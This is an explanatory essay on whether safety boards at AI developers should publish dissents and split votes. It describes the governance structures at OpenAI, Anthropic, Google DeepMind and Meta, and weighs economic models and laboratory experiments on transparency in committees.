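# Should safety boards at AI developers publish dissents and split votes?

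## Who decides on safety at AI developers, and what could be published

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have committees or officers who judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Here, "safety board" means any standing body at a developer that advises on or decides these questions, whatever its official name. Safety boards meet in private. Developers publish the conclusion, often with much of the test evidence behind it, but outsiders rarely learn whether the members agreed. Some other institutions that make hard technical decisions, especially central banks and appeal courts, publish their disagreements. Whether AI developers should do the same depends on whether publication would improve decisions and whether it would give the public better grounds for trusting them.

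Suppose a safety board of five is considering a new model. Three members think the safeguards against misuse are good enough. Two think the testers gave up too early and that a determined attacker would get through within weeks. The board recommends release, the chief executive approves, and the company publishes a report stating that its safeguards are sufficient. Customers, regulators and employees in other departments can't tell from the report that two members disagreed. This was a split vote, meaning one that was not unanimous. If the two members put their disagreement on record, with or without reasons, each of them has dissented.

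Developers' real announcements use the same collective voice. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote "We now believe" when announcing that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. OpenAI had already slowed work on the model in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had not disclosed at the time who made that decision.

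Competent people behind such a "we" could well disagree over the same evidence, because the developers themselves describe these decisions as matters of judgment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, defines capability thresholds in words. For instance, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Test scores inform the finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but the finding itself is a "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly acknowledges that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. When Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

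### OpenAI: a group that advises, a chief executive who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group of leaders from several departments. Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff send SAG a Capabilities Report with the test results. SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as having outside experts try to get dangerous help from the model. A model over a threshold also has a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it and the remaining risk. SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes fixes.

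Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership, defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership can act without SAG's participation, and OpenAI says SAG has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

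SAG's chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Appendix B sets no quorum or majority requirement and does not require a vote, though members may well vote out of habit. On a literal reading, a chair who favoured release could send that recommendation up even if every other member disagreed.

SAG has the final say on a few matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given capability could lead to mass harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when staff cannot tell. A model outside the framework needs no recommendation from SAG, so a disagreement about coverage could matter as much as one about release.

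Outsiders easily misread this arrangement. The article in The Next Web relies on a Financial Times report, disputed by OpenAI, that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. The article says this team had authority over the decision when a model reached a critical threshold. The team never had that authority on paper, since Appendix B gives the decision to the CEO or a delegate, on SAG's advice.

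These rules may not last, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later it was still using the existing framework's thresholds to classify Astra. A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law and refers readers back to Appendix B for who decides on deployment. It usefully adds a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. SAG's recommendations feed into this justification. If the rules gave members the right, a member who thought those conditions already existed could record that view there.

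### Anthropic: two officials, and sometimes two boards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) ties decisions to the Risk Report, a public assessment of the risks of the company's models and its reasons for continuing. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its own experts write the draft, then the company asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a designated member of staff. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the commitment to have an RSO dates from the first version of the policy in 2023. The CEO and RSO decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. The policy has no tie-break if they disagree.

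Afterwards the CEO and RSO send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to elect directors. Normally the Board and the Trust only receive these papers, but both must explicitly approve the report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger because other companies' models pose much of it anyway. Requiring the extra approval is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure will find it persuasive that others are doing the same thing.

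Disagreement among Anthropic's staff therefore reaches the company's leadership in writing, which is more than Appendix B guarantees at OpenAI. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic may also use the feedback to improve the report, so readers of the final text can miss that a successful objection was ever made.

Different rules apply to outside reviewers. When Anthropic brings in an external reviewer under the policy's full procedure, it asks for a public report covering whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why. The company may not restrict what the reviewer publishes, except to protect confidential information. Such a review is required only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can request a public or private review at other times.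 Anthropic therefore already has a rule for publishing dissent by people who do not work there.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google (2026). An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements it. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without the usual capability assessment. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement overall but its governance section "thin".

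Meta gives the decision to fewer people. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model its risk level before safeguards. Research and product teams then review the risk that remains after safeguards, joined by reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". Finally, the Chief AI Officer or the Director asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves deployment. If the two disagree, the Chief AI Officer can be expected to prevail, since he or she supervises the Director and the framework elsewhere makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta promises to describe the internal process that recommended the model in a report accompanying each major release, but that description need not include anyone's objections.

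### A disagreement without a vote

The phrase "publish the split votes" assumes that somebody voted. At these companies that is often doubtful.

| Decision | Who takes it | What a disagreement could leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| SAG's recommendation at OpenAI | The chair, where the group needs a final decision | Members' objections, if someone writes them down; a count only if the chair calls a vote |
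| Release at OpenAI | The CEO or a delegate | A gap between SAG's advice and the decision |
| Ordinary Risk Report at Anthropic | The CEO and the RSO | Critical feedback from staff |
| Risk Report at Anthropic that leans on marginal risk | The CEO and the RSO, with approval from the Board and the Trust | A split vote on the Board or among the trustees |
| Model release at Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum | A split vote, if the forum votes |
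| Model release at Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Reviewers' objections |

A rule that covered only votes would miss most of this, and a company could avoid it by no longer holding votes. The rule would also miss what may be the most telling event, a chief executive releasing a model against the safety board's advice. The board may have been unanimous in that case, leaving no dissent to publish. Outsiders would surely want to know about such a release more than about a 3–2 vote that the chief executive followed.

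### Five choices in a publication rule

People who argue about publishing dissent often have different rules in mind. A rule has to specify what the developer publishes, when and to whom, whether names appear, and whether anyone must write the dissent down. An objection to one version may not apply to another.

The least a developer could publish is the tally, the count of votes on each side without names. In the made-up case, outsiders would learn from "3–2" that the decision was close, but not why. They would learn much more from the reasons, because two members who think the testing was too short call for a different response from two who fear that someone will steal the model. A deliberation record, meaning minutes or a transcript of what members said before they voted, can also include voiced disagreement, the doubts that a member raises in discussion but drops before the vote.

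A dissent is riskier to publish than a vote tally because it explains more. A tally is no use to an attacker, but a dissent that describes a hole in the safeguards might be very useful until someone closes it. OpenAI and Anthropic already allow themselves to redact safety-sensitive material from what they publish, and they could treat dissents the same way. But the side that won the argument would then be editing the dissent.

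Leaving out names only partly hides how each member voted. On a board of five, two dissenters could be any of ten pairs and a lone dissenter any of five people, but colleagues who know who the sceptics are will usually guess correctly. A unanimous tally reveals everyone's vote. Attribution, the linking of a vote or an opinion to a particular member, is also riskier for some members than for others. A governor of the US Federal Reserve serves a term of up to fourteen years, whereas a member of SAG serves for one year, and the leadership whose release plans that member might publicly oppose decides whether they serve another.

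Publication delays matter more here than in slower fields. The Federal Reserve withholds the transcripts of its rate-setting meetings for about five years. After the same delay, a dissent about an AI release would be useful to historians, but it would concern a model that hardly anyone still used, released under rules long since replaced. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect, from 3.0 to 3.4, between late February and early July 2026. A regulator deciding whether to intervene needs the information within weeks, while the company can still withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards. Even that is too late if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download.

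A safety board could share a dissent with only the directors, an outside reviewer or a regulator, rather than the general public. Anthropic already shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance, and a more heavily edited version with everyone else. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Sharing a dissent more widely would reach more people who might act on it or leak it.

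Unless someone is required to write dissents down, there may be none to release if a developer later decides to publish them or a court orders disclosure. OpenAI undertakes to document "SAG's decision and reasoning", but a chair could do that without recording that any members disagreed. Internal channels for reporting violations do not cover such disagreements. Anthropic, for example, lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, but a colleague who follows every procedure and reaches the wrong conclusion about a model has not breached it.

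### Why central banks and courts are the usual comparisons

The Federal Open Market Committee, which has up to twelve voting members, sets interest rates in the United States. The statement it issues after each meeting lists the members who voted against the decision. The committee is a useful comparison for safety boards because it publishes votes at once, minutes within weeks and transcripts only after years, so researchers can study the effects of publishing each.

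The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, has nine members with one vote each, and it publishes how each member voted along with the decision. Like a safety board, it has a few experts make repeated judgments under uncertainty, on questions where later events give at least some indication of who was right.

Courts differ in whether they disclose disagreement among judges. US Supreme Court justices publish signed dissents, while the Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps any division secret. A written dissent records a judge's vote and also makes an argument to later judges.

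Two opposing effects appear in the research on all three. When others will see what members say or how they vote, members may prepare better (the discipline effect) or hide or shade their views (the conformity effect). Either effect could dominate on a safety board, and how far the evidence applies depends partly on members' power. A central banker's vote counts towards the outcome. A director's or trustee's vote at Anthropic would too when a Risk Report relies on marginal risk, so the comparison there is fairly close. It is much looser for SAG, where the chair's view can prevail over a member's, and the chief executive's over the chair's, without a vote.

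## What formal models predict when votes are made public

In a simple example, a safety board has five members who each judge correctly 80% of the time and make up their minds independently. Before the vote, an outsider thinks the AI model under review is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A member is four times as likely to vote "safe" when the AI model is safe (80%) as when it is unsafe (20%), so each "safe" vote multiplies the outsider's odds of safety by four, and each "unsafe" vote divides them by four. Opposite votes cancel out, so the odds depend only on the margin. A 5–0 vote for "safe" raises them from even to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1.

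| Vote for "safe" | Odds of safety | Chance that the AI model is safe | How often the board divides this way, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 32.8% |
| 4–1 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 41.6% |
| 3–2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 25.6% |

An outsider who hears only that the majority voted "safe" should put the chance that the verdict is right at 94.2%, the weighted average of the three rows. That is much too confident for the 3–2 votes, about a quarter of the total, because a 3–2 verdict is no stronger evidence than one member's vote. Two votes in three are split even though every member is good at the job, so an outsider would be wrong to read each split as a sign of incompetence.

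These figures no longer hold if members rely on the same evidence. SAG's members at OpenAI, for example, all start from one Capabilities Report, which won't show them a weakness that the testers missed. If all five simply followed a report that is right 80% of the time, a 5–0 vote for "safe" would imply an 80% chance of safety, the same as a single vote. Suppose instead that an outsider can't tell how the board works, and gives even chances to full independence and to full reliance on one report. A 5–0 vote for "safe" then comes up 56.4% of the time when the AI model is safe and 10.0% of the time when it isn't, so the chance of safety is 56.4 ÷ (56.4 + 10.0), or about 85%. A 4–1 vote is now more reassuring than a unanimous one. It still implies a 98.5% chance of safety, because the dissent proves that the members weren't all following the same report. Real boards share only some of their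 evidence, so the gap between the two votes would be smaller.

Gersbach and Hahn (2008), in *Should the individual voting records of central bankers be published?*, face a similar objection, since central bankers all get the same data from their staff. They answer that some people are better than others at judging how to respond to the data, and quote the former Federal Reserve official Alan Blinder, who called monetary policy "as much art as science". The same answer applies to safety boards when members disagree about how to interpret a test, but not when the problem is that a test was never run.

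### Copying and coasting

Three members who are each right 80% of the time and vote independently will reach the right majority decision 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. If one member always copies another, those two always form a majority, so the third member's vote never changes the outcome and the board is right only 80% of the time.

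Copying also makes the tally misleading. In a 2–1 vote for "safe", one of the "safe" votes is a copy of the other. That leaves one independent judgment on each side, so the chance that "safe" is correct is 50%. An outsider who believes the three votes are independent will put it at 80%.

In its simplest form, the conformity effect does not require publication, because members may go along with the people in the room. For committees that vote aloud, Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures*, propose collecting votes for the competing views alternately, so that the running count stays level, with no majority to join, for as long as possible. Simultaneous voting prevents members from copying votes, since they all vote before seeing anyone else's. Publication adds a new audience, and members may start voting with that audience in mind. The US Supreme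 Court made this argument informally in its 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, warning that people who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances".

The board of five also illustrates the discipline effect. A member changes the outcome only when the other four split 2–2, which happens about 15% of the time. If she stops preparing and votes at random, her accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but the board's falls only from 94.2% to 89.6%. Outsiders who see only the board's decisions would struggle to notice. Published votes would reveal her lower accuracy once the results of enough decisions became known.

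Economists have long had a general argument for this kind of openness. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) begins from Bengt Holmström's 1979 finding that when effort is hidden, an employer never loses by learning more about what an employee does. This result assumes that the employer can tie rewards to whatever she sees. If she can't, and people work mainly to build a reputation, more information can leave her worse off. For example, people have less reason to work hard to prove their ability when everyone already knows it precisely.

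### Seeing the verdict and seeing the result

Prat studied a different danger, that an expert will ignore what he knows. In his model, a single expert receives a private impression of the facts and decides whether to act on it. He wants his employer to think he is competent, though neither of them knows whether he is. The employer always sees whether the action succeeded, and Prat asked whether she should also see the action itself.

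His abstract worked example can be restated as a safety review. In that version, half of all reviewers are able and half of all AI models are dangerous. An able reviewer always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one, while a weak reviewer guesses every time. A reviewer whose impression is "dangerous" therefore has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one whose impression is "safe".

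Suppose the employer sees the verdict and expects reviewers to be honest. If the AI model turns out to be dangerous, the employer puts the probability that a reviewer who said so is able at two-thirds, and concludes that one who called it safe is weak. If the model turns out to be safe, neither verdict changes the employer's opinion. Saying "dangerous" never makes a reviewer look worse than saying "safe" and sometimes makes him look better, so every reviewer wants to say it, whatever his impression. Reviewers stop reporting honestly, and the verdict is right only half the time. The employer also can't tell the able reviewers from the weak ones, because they all give the same answer.

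If she sees only whether the reviewer succeeded or failed, he does best by succeeding as often as he can. He therefore follows his impression and is right five times out of eight.

This result depends on one verdict being much better evidence of talent than the other. If able reviewers also recognised safe AI models at least three-quarters of the time, reviewers would still report honestly when their verdicts were published, and the employer would gain by seeing them. Prat proves more generally that if the two verdicts are close enough in how strongly they indicate talent, revealing the expert's action leaves decisions as good as before and makes it easier to pick good experts. If the gap is too large, revealing the action makes both the decisions and the choice of experts worse. Reviewers would raise too many alarms if their profession admired people for spotting dangers, and too few if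 it admired people for seeing through false alarms.

Only the fear of failure deters this conformism, so it matters whether anyone learns how the decision turned out. Prat shows that the more reliably an employer observes consequences, the more of an employee's actions she can safely observe. He infers that she should not reveal an action before its consequences are known. This advice fits AI releases badly because attackers and ordinary users will test a model that a developer releases, but nobody finds out whether a withheld model would have done harm. A member who calls for withholding a model in order to look rigorous therefore runs little risk of being proved wrong if the company agrees. Waiting for consequences before publishing the vote would also keep it from regulators during the weeks when they could still act on it.

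Letting people see the consequences of a decision doesn't always improve it. In Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency*, an expert who expects people to learn the outcome may lean towards whichever answer is most likely to be correct, which can be a bad decision when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose an AI model is 90% likely to be safe, and releasing a dangerous one would do fifty times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. A reviewer who is judged by how many votes they get right should say "safe". But if a needless delay does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 from release and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from delay, so the company should wait.

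### How the voting rule changes the prediction

Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, models committee members who care about their careers. When votes are secret, outsiders can judge each member only by the group's decision, and members vote more often for the option that the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often, which makes the committee more conservative than the rule alone would. When individual votes are public, this effect disappears and the committee passes more reforms. Levy also finds that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness if the committee has the right voting rule.

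The same reasoning applies to a safety board if "release" replaces "reform". If four of five members must approve a release, publishing votes makes the board less cautious and more willing to release than secret voting would. If four of five must instead vote to block a release, publishing votes makes blocking more likely. Whether published votes would slow developers down therefore depends on the voting rule.

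In Levy's model, members vote without conferring, which no real safety board does. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* adds discussion before the vote and requires unanimity to change the status quo. In this model, publishing individual votes, with or without the discussion, stops members from pooling what they know, but it also makes errors less likely when the status quo is the right choice. If the status quo is "don't release", a board that publishes its votes would know less but would approve fewer dangerous AI models. A safety-minded regulator might accept that trade-off, although the board would presumably also hold back some safe AI models.

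### Why committees close ranks

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models two committee members who talk before deciding whether to approve a project that looks unattractive at the outset. Competent members always judge the project's value correctly, and incompetent ones guess. No member knows whether he is competent. The public never learns the project's true value, so it can judge the members only by their decision and how far they seem to agree.

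Two competent members can't disagree in this model, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is incompetent. If each member has a 50% chance of being competent, the public raises its estimate to 60% when they agree and lowers it to 33% when they disagree. Both members, including the one who lost the argument, are better off pretending that they agreed. Visser and Swank conclude that the members will show a united front in their votes and in what they say about the meeting.

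The calculation for the board of five assumed that members vote according to their own judgment. If they agree on a position first, outsiders will see a run of 5–0 votes and wrongly conclude that each release is 99.9% likely to be safe, so a published tally could lose most of its value.

The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that competent people are never wrong. If they were right only 80% of the time, like the members of the imaginary board, disagreement would lower each member's reputation from 50% to about 45% instead of 33%. The pressure to appear unanimous thus depends partly on whether the public understands that good experts often disagree. A company that routinely published split votes might teach people this, but the reputations of the first few dissenters would suffer before the public learned it.

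Members' wish to look competent can distort the decision as well as how they present it. In the two-member case, the project deserves approval only if both members privately judge it good. The public knows this and infers from approval that the members agreed, which raises each member's reputation to 60%. Rejection lowers it to 45%, because the members might have disagreed. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve a project they disagree about, even though its expected value is negative. Concern for reputation always pushes members towards the decision that seemed unlikely beforehand, so it would push a board that usually approves releases towards refusal.

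Visser and Swank compare this with the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that the Kennedy administration approved in 1961. The CIA officials who had conceived the plan described it too favorably. Several others in the group had serious doubts but kept quiet about them or let the officials persuade them. In the model, too, the members who care most about their reputations have the strongest incentive to exaggerate.

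The voting rule can reduce this distortion. If a simple majority of favourable judgments is enough to justify a project, and the committee has an odd number of members, approval and rejection reflect the same average level of agreement. Neither decision looks better than the other, so members have no reason to distort their views. Safety boards probably can't rely on this exception, because when a wrongful release does far more harm than a wrongful delay, three favourable judgments out of five shouldn't be enough to justify release.

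Unanimity lets whoever cares least about reputation decide, which works well as long as members can't mislead each other. When they can, it may waste information. Suppose two of five members care little about reputation and three care a great deal. Under unanimity, the two effectively decide, and they ignore the other three because they expect them to exaggerate, so the decision rests on two honest opinions. Under a majority rule, one of the three who care about reputation has the deciding vote, and those three share their views honestly. The decision then rests on three opinions, although these members are too keen to approve.

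Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that if a committee must publish its whole discussion, members will hold the real discussion beforehand, in private. Researchers can test this prediction using the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee. If it holds for safety boards, requiring them to publish records of their deliberations might lead to tidy formal meetings, with the useful argument left in private chats.

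### When a member's seat is at stake

The strongest theoretical case against publishing votes comes from Gersbach and Hahn. In their model, council members care most about keeping their seats. Half are able, so they judge correctly with a fixed probability above one half, and the rest can only guess. Each member knows which kind he is. A member can commit to a position at the start of the discussion or wait to hear the others before voting. After one term the government decides whom to keep, and a second term follows.

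When the proceedings are secret, weak members usefully wait and then vote with the majority of their more confident colleagues. The government sees only whether the council got the decision right, and keeps or replaces all the members together. When the proceedings are public, waiting reveals that a member is weak, so weak members commit early to a guess. This gives each of them an even chance of looking able, but their guesses count as much as able members' judgments. The government then keeps the members who were right and replaces the rest, so the second council is stronger.

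Gersbach and Hahn's formulas show the size of this trade-off for a council of five whose able members are right 80% of the time.

| | Correct decision in the first term | Correct decision in the second term |
|---|---|---|
| Secret proceedings | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Published proceedings | 76.5% | 86.0% |

Publishing votes causes a loss of 7.5 percentage points in the first term and a gain of 1.4 in the second. Gersbach and Hahn report a net loss for any council of more than one member, however much weight the second term receives. They base this on computed cases and have no general proof. The model also covers only two terms. Over more terms, the benefits of better selection might build up, but the guessing would return in every term in which members were still trying to keep their seats.

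What boards publish matters too. In the model, the government sees the complete history of the decision, including who committed early and who waited, which is closer to a deliberation record than to a list of final votes. If boards disclosed only the final votes, weak members could go on listening to better-informed colleagues. The government would also learn less about who deserved to stay, since a weak member who followed the majority would have the same record as the people he followed.

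### Looking competent or looking loyal

Members may care more about showing whose side they are on than about looking clever. *Polarization and Publicity* (Stasavage 2007) models a representative whose constituents aren't sure that he shares their interests. In a public debate, he can prove his loyalty by sticking to the position they expect, even when he has learned something that counts against it. His colleagues therefore discount what he says, and the two sides stay just as far apart. In private, he can concede a point without looking disloyal, so opinions have more chance to converge. Privacy also protects a representative who really is serving someone else's interests.

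A safety board could face the same problem if it included, for example, a head of product and a head of safety research, each watched by their own department. Publication would then produce more dissents, the opposite of what Visser and Swank predict, but the dissents would mostly show which department each member came from. Publication may also worsen the board's choice of topics. In Ash, Morelli and Van Weelden's *Elections and Divisiveness*, politicians spend too much time on divisive issues, because these reveal their preferences, and too little on issues where everyone wants the same thing. More transparency can make this worse. Members of a safety board might argue in public about whether to release at all while nobody checks whether the testers had enough time.

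*Voting Transparency in a Monetary Union* (Gersbach and Hahn, 2009) models a shared central bank whose members are appointed by national politicians, and finds that publishing votes lowers overall welfare. VoxEU's *Should ECB minutes be published* applies the argument to the European Central Bank and opposes publishing minutes or votes under members' names. The conclusion can change within a single country. Gersbach and Hahn note that their earlier work found possible benefits from publication where central bankers pursue different objectives, because votes can help the public identify members whose aims differ from its own.

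In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma model committees whose members differ in competence and bias. Public voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions than secret voting when biases are large, but worse ones when they are small. This suggests that the case for publishing votes is stronger when board members have a large financial stake in a release than when they have nothing to gain either way.

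In Gersbach and Hahn's model, the government learns how members behaved only through publication. At an AI developer, the people a member most needs to please may know her views even if the company doesn't publish them. OpenAI's leadership controls the membership of its Safety Advisory Group and can probably find out who objected, so secrecy gives a member little protection from her employer. Publication would also show her vote to other researchers, regulators and future employers, some of whom might think better of her for disagreeing. Visser and Swank accept that their result may not hold for someone who wants a reputation for independent thinking, such as an academic on an advisory committee. Publication might lead such members to voice disagreement they would otherwise keep to themselves.

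### The tally without names

Theorists disagree about whether to publish vote counts without names. Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* describes a voting model by Gradwohl in which this gives the worst chance of the right outcome. Naming the voters or announcing only the result does better, because people then have little reason to vote insincerely. When outsiders see only the count, a voter can change what they infer about him by changing the count. If the other four members of a five-person board have voted "safe", for instance, his "safe" vote would make the tally unanimous and reveal how he voted, whereas an "unsafe" vote would leave outsiders guessing which of the five dissented.

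In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's model, "secret" voting also discloses the totals, yet it does better than named voting when biases are small. This result and Gradwohl's can both be true, because Gradwohl assumes that voters care about privacy, while Mattozzi and Nakaguma assume that they care about looking competent. A company choosing between publishing a tally and publishing named votes would need to know whether its board members worry more about privacy or about looking competent.

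### What the models leave out

In Prat's model, as in Visser and Swank's and Gersbach and Hahn's, members receive an impression of the facts without any effort, so being watched can't make them prepare better. These models can therefore measure the harm done by conformity, but they exclude better preparation, the main benefit that supporters of publication expect. This is a serious limitation when people cite them against publishing votes. In *Committees As Active Audiences*, Swank and Visser (2018) do let members decide how much information to gather, and they treat colleagues as an audience in their own right.

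Many of the comparisons also assume that when people could settle into several patterns of behavior, they settle into a good one. Under secrecy, every member of Gersbach and Hahn's council could vote the same way regardless of the evidence, and no member could improve the outcome by changing only his own vote. Gersbach and Hahn set such cases aside, arguing that members can talk in private and agree on something better. That is reasonable for a council that works well, but members of a safety board who fear their chief executive may not manage to coordinate, and then the model makes secrecy look better than it would be.

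Formal models show that publishing votes can make decisions worse even when everyone is rational and nobody leaks anything dangerous. They can't predict how large the effect would be at a particular company, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured there, such as how much members value their reputations compared with a sound decision, and how often competent reviewers disagree.

These models also leave out written dissents. In them, members only cast votes or send simple signals, which outsiders use to judge who is competent or loyal. If a member writes that "the testers stopped after two days, and the attack we feared takes a week," outsiders have a claim they can investigate, whatever they think of the member.

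## Laboratory experiments on secret and open committees

Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes tested the theory of published votes on 132 students in Zurich in May 2013. Their paper, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, describes a game for two voters and an observer. A coin toss selected either a blue jar, with 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, or a red jar with the opposite mix, and the voters had to work out which. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed and getting a ball that always matched the jar's colour. A poorly informed voter got a ball drawn at random from the jar, which matched only 55% of the time. Voters knew whether they were well or poorly informed.

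Each of the two voters first sent a message naming a colour, or declined to name one. They then chatted on screen for 90 seconds before voting. Blue was the default, and the committee chose red only if both voted for it. The observer then learned the jar's colour and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. The voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate. In some sessions the observer saw only the committee's decision, in others the individual votes too, and in the most open sessions the messages and chat as well.

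| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions, blue jar | Wrong decisions, red jar | Wrong decisions, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The overall error rate rose from 27.0% to 33.3%, a smaller change than the paper's title suggests, and judging by the standard errors, chance could explain it. Open committees made more mistakes than secret ones when red was right and fewer when blue was, because they often failed to get the two votes that red required. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference between the jars.

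If blue stands for holding an AI model back and red for releasing it, publishing the votes would cut the share of dangerous models that the committee released from 28.3% to 15.5%, but raise the share of safe models it held back from 25.8% to 46.1%. But if release is the default and both members must agree to stop it, the same figures mean that publication raises the share of dangerous models released from 25.8% to 46.1%. Release is arguably the default at OpenAI, where the leadership can act without the company's Safety Advisory Group. The effects might run in the same direction on a real safety board, but their sizes won't carry over from a game with jars.

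### What the voters told each other

When observers saw only the decision, the voters were almost perfectly honest. Every well-informed voter truthfully reported the colour of his ball in the first message, and every poorly informed voter deferred to a partner who held a ball of the other colour and said she was well informed.

When the whole discussion was public, voters had a reason not to admit that they were poorly informed. Only about half said in the chat whether they were well or poorly informed. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and just over half of these claims were lies. Poorly informed voters now deferred to a partner's claim less than half the time, even though it was still better evidence than their own ball. Changing a vote after the first message revealed that the voter was poorly informed, since a well-informed voter had no reason to change.

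A cautious company would probably publish votes but keep discussion private, so the results for that arrangement matter most. The model allows several patterns of behaviour, and in a 2016 draft Fehrler and Hughes expected the most cooperative one, in which voters share everything in private, agree on the best answer and vote for it together, so that publishing votes does no harm. In the laboratory, 19.2% of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the colour of their ball and another 4.8% kept quiet about it. Observers judged each voter on his own vote and ignored whether the committee had got it right, so a well-informed voter lost nothing by misleading his partner and could hope to stand out if she voted wrongly.

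Publication is supposed to help outsiders recognise good members. Under secrecy, the observers estimated the chance that a voter was well informed at 53.5% on average for well-informed voters and 37.4% for poorly informed ones, a gap of 16 points. The gap stayed at 16 points when only the votes were published and widened to 31 when the discussion was published as well. In this game, publishing only the votes distorted the decisions without making the better members easier to identify.

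### Groups that begin by disagreeing

Psychologists have mostly studied whether disagreement helps a committee, which is a separate question from whether outsiders should see it. They often use a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the private facts.

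Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose a long-haul pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only three of the best candidate's good points and all three bad ones, while it listed all four of each rival's good points and only two of the bad ones. The students wrote down their preferences privately, and the researchers used these to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

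| Group at the start of the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The middle rows show two benefits of disagreement. A dissenter who is right gives the group the correct answer to consider. Disagreement also helped when nobody started with the correct answer, because people talked longer and brought up more of what they knew. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that began in agreement exchanged no facts because its members stopped once they discovered that they liked the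 same candidate.

The evidence is weaker for groups whose members disagree but are all wrong. The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, and about three in four of these groups still failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also report that when Garold Stasser and William Titus first tested the idea in 1985, groups with conflicting preferences did no better than groups in agreement (12% against 24% correct). The 2006 experiment is the better test because it controlled more tightly who disagreed with whom, although the researchers couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random.

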